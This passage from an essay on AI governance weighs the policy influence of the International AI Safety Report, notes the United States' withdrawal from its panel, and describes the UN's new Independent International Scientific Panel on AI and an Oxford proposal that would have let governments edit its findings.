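It is hard to trace a particular law or regulation to the report. DSIT (2025) expected the first edition to inform "crucial discussions" at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, told a seminar shortly afterwards that it had not (Knott, in *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*). But this was a single remark on a slide, and a report can influence officials without appearing in a summit's conclusions. PR Newswire (2026) carried a similar promise that the second edition would inform the Indian summit.

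Panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries. Australia's industry department has put a summary of Bengio and colleagues' 2026 edition on its website, naming the Australian panel member and the local organisations that reviewed the drafts. This helps Australian officials find the report's conclusions, but it is not evidence that the department changed a policy because of them.

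The exercises are the clearest case of officials using the report to practise making decisions. France later signed the Paris Call, whose promise to share warnings about serious incidents resembles one of the priorities. But many other people had been asking for the same thing, so the exercise may have had no influence.

The United States declined to back the second edition of the report, as *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a newsletter by equitablefutures, points out. The US government had nominated a Commerce Department official, Saif Khan, to the panel for the first edition. Of the 30 countries that nominated members for that edition, only the United States is missing from the panel list in the second. The report was still published, because no government has a veto. But the absence of the United States matters because most of the leading developers are American, and no other government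 has as much influence over them.

Britain has said it will run the secretariat until governments agree on a long-term international host for the report. An international host would make the report less dependent on one country's budget and one minister's choice of chair.

### The United Nations' scientific panel

The UN could provide such a home, but it has set up its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied for its 40 seats, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed a list, and the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. No country can have more than two members. In March the panel's members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

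This gives the panel a stronger claim to speak for the world than a report whose chair was appointed by one government. The panel also has a wider scope, which includes the benefits of AI as well as the risks, and subjects such as human rights, education and child safety. However, it covers only non-military matters. Like Bengio's report, it makes no policy recommendations, and the UN cannot approve or change its findings.

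The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first results on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. Its *Preliminary Report* warns that safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities, and that clear evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on it. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

These conclusions closely match those of Bengio's own report, but that is weak evidence that they are correct. Bengio led both projects, and Mila reports that several of its people worked on the UN document. Both teams also read much of the same research. A government that wanted an independent second opinion would need different experts or, better, new data.

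The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have given governments more control. A council of their representatives could have changed any passage of the annual report by a two-thirds majority, and members who disagreed could have added footnotes. In a council of 30 countries, 20 could rewrite a finding and 11 could block a change. Ministers might take a text more seriously if their own representatives had voted for it, but 20 governments that wanted to attract AI investment could also soften a warning that the scientists thought correct. The UN chose to protect the scientists from such edits, as Britain had done, so its panel also has to persuade governments that have not approved its report.
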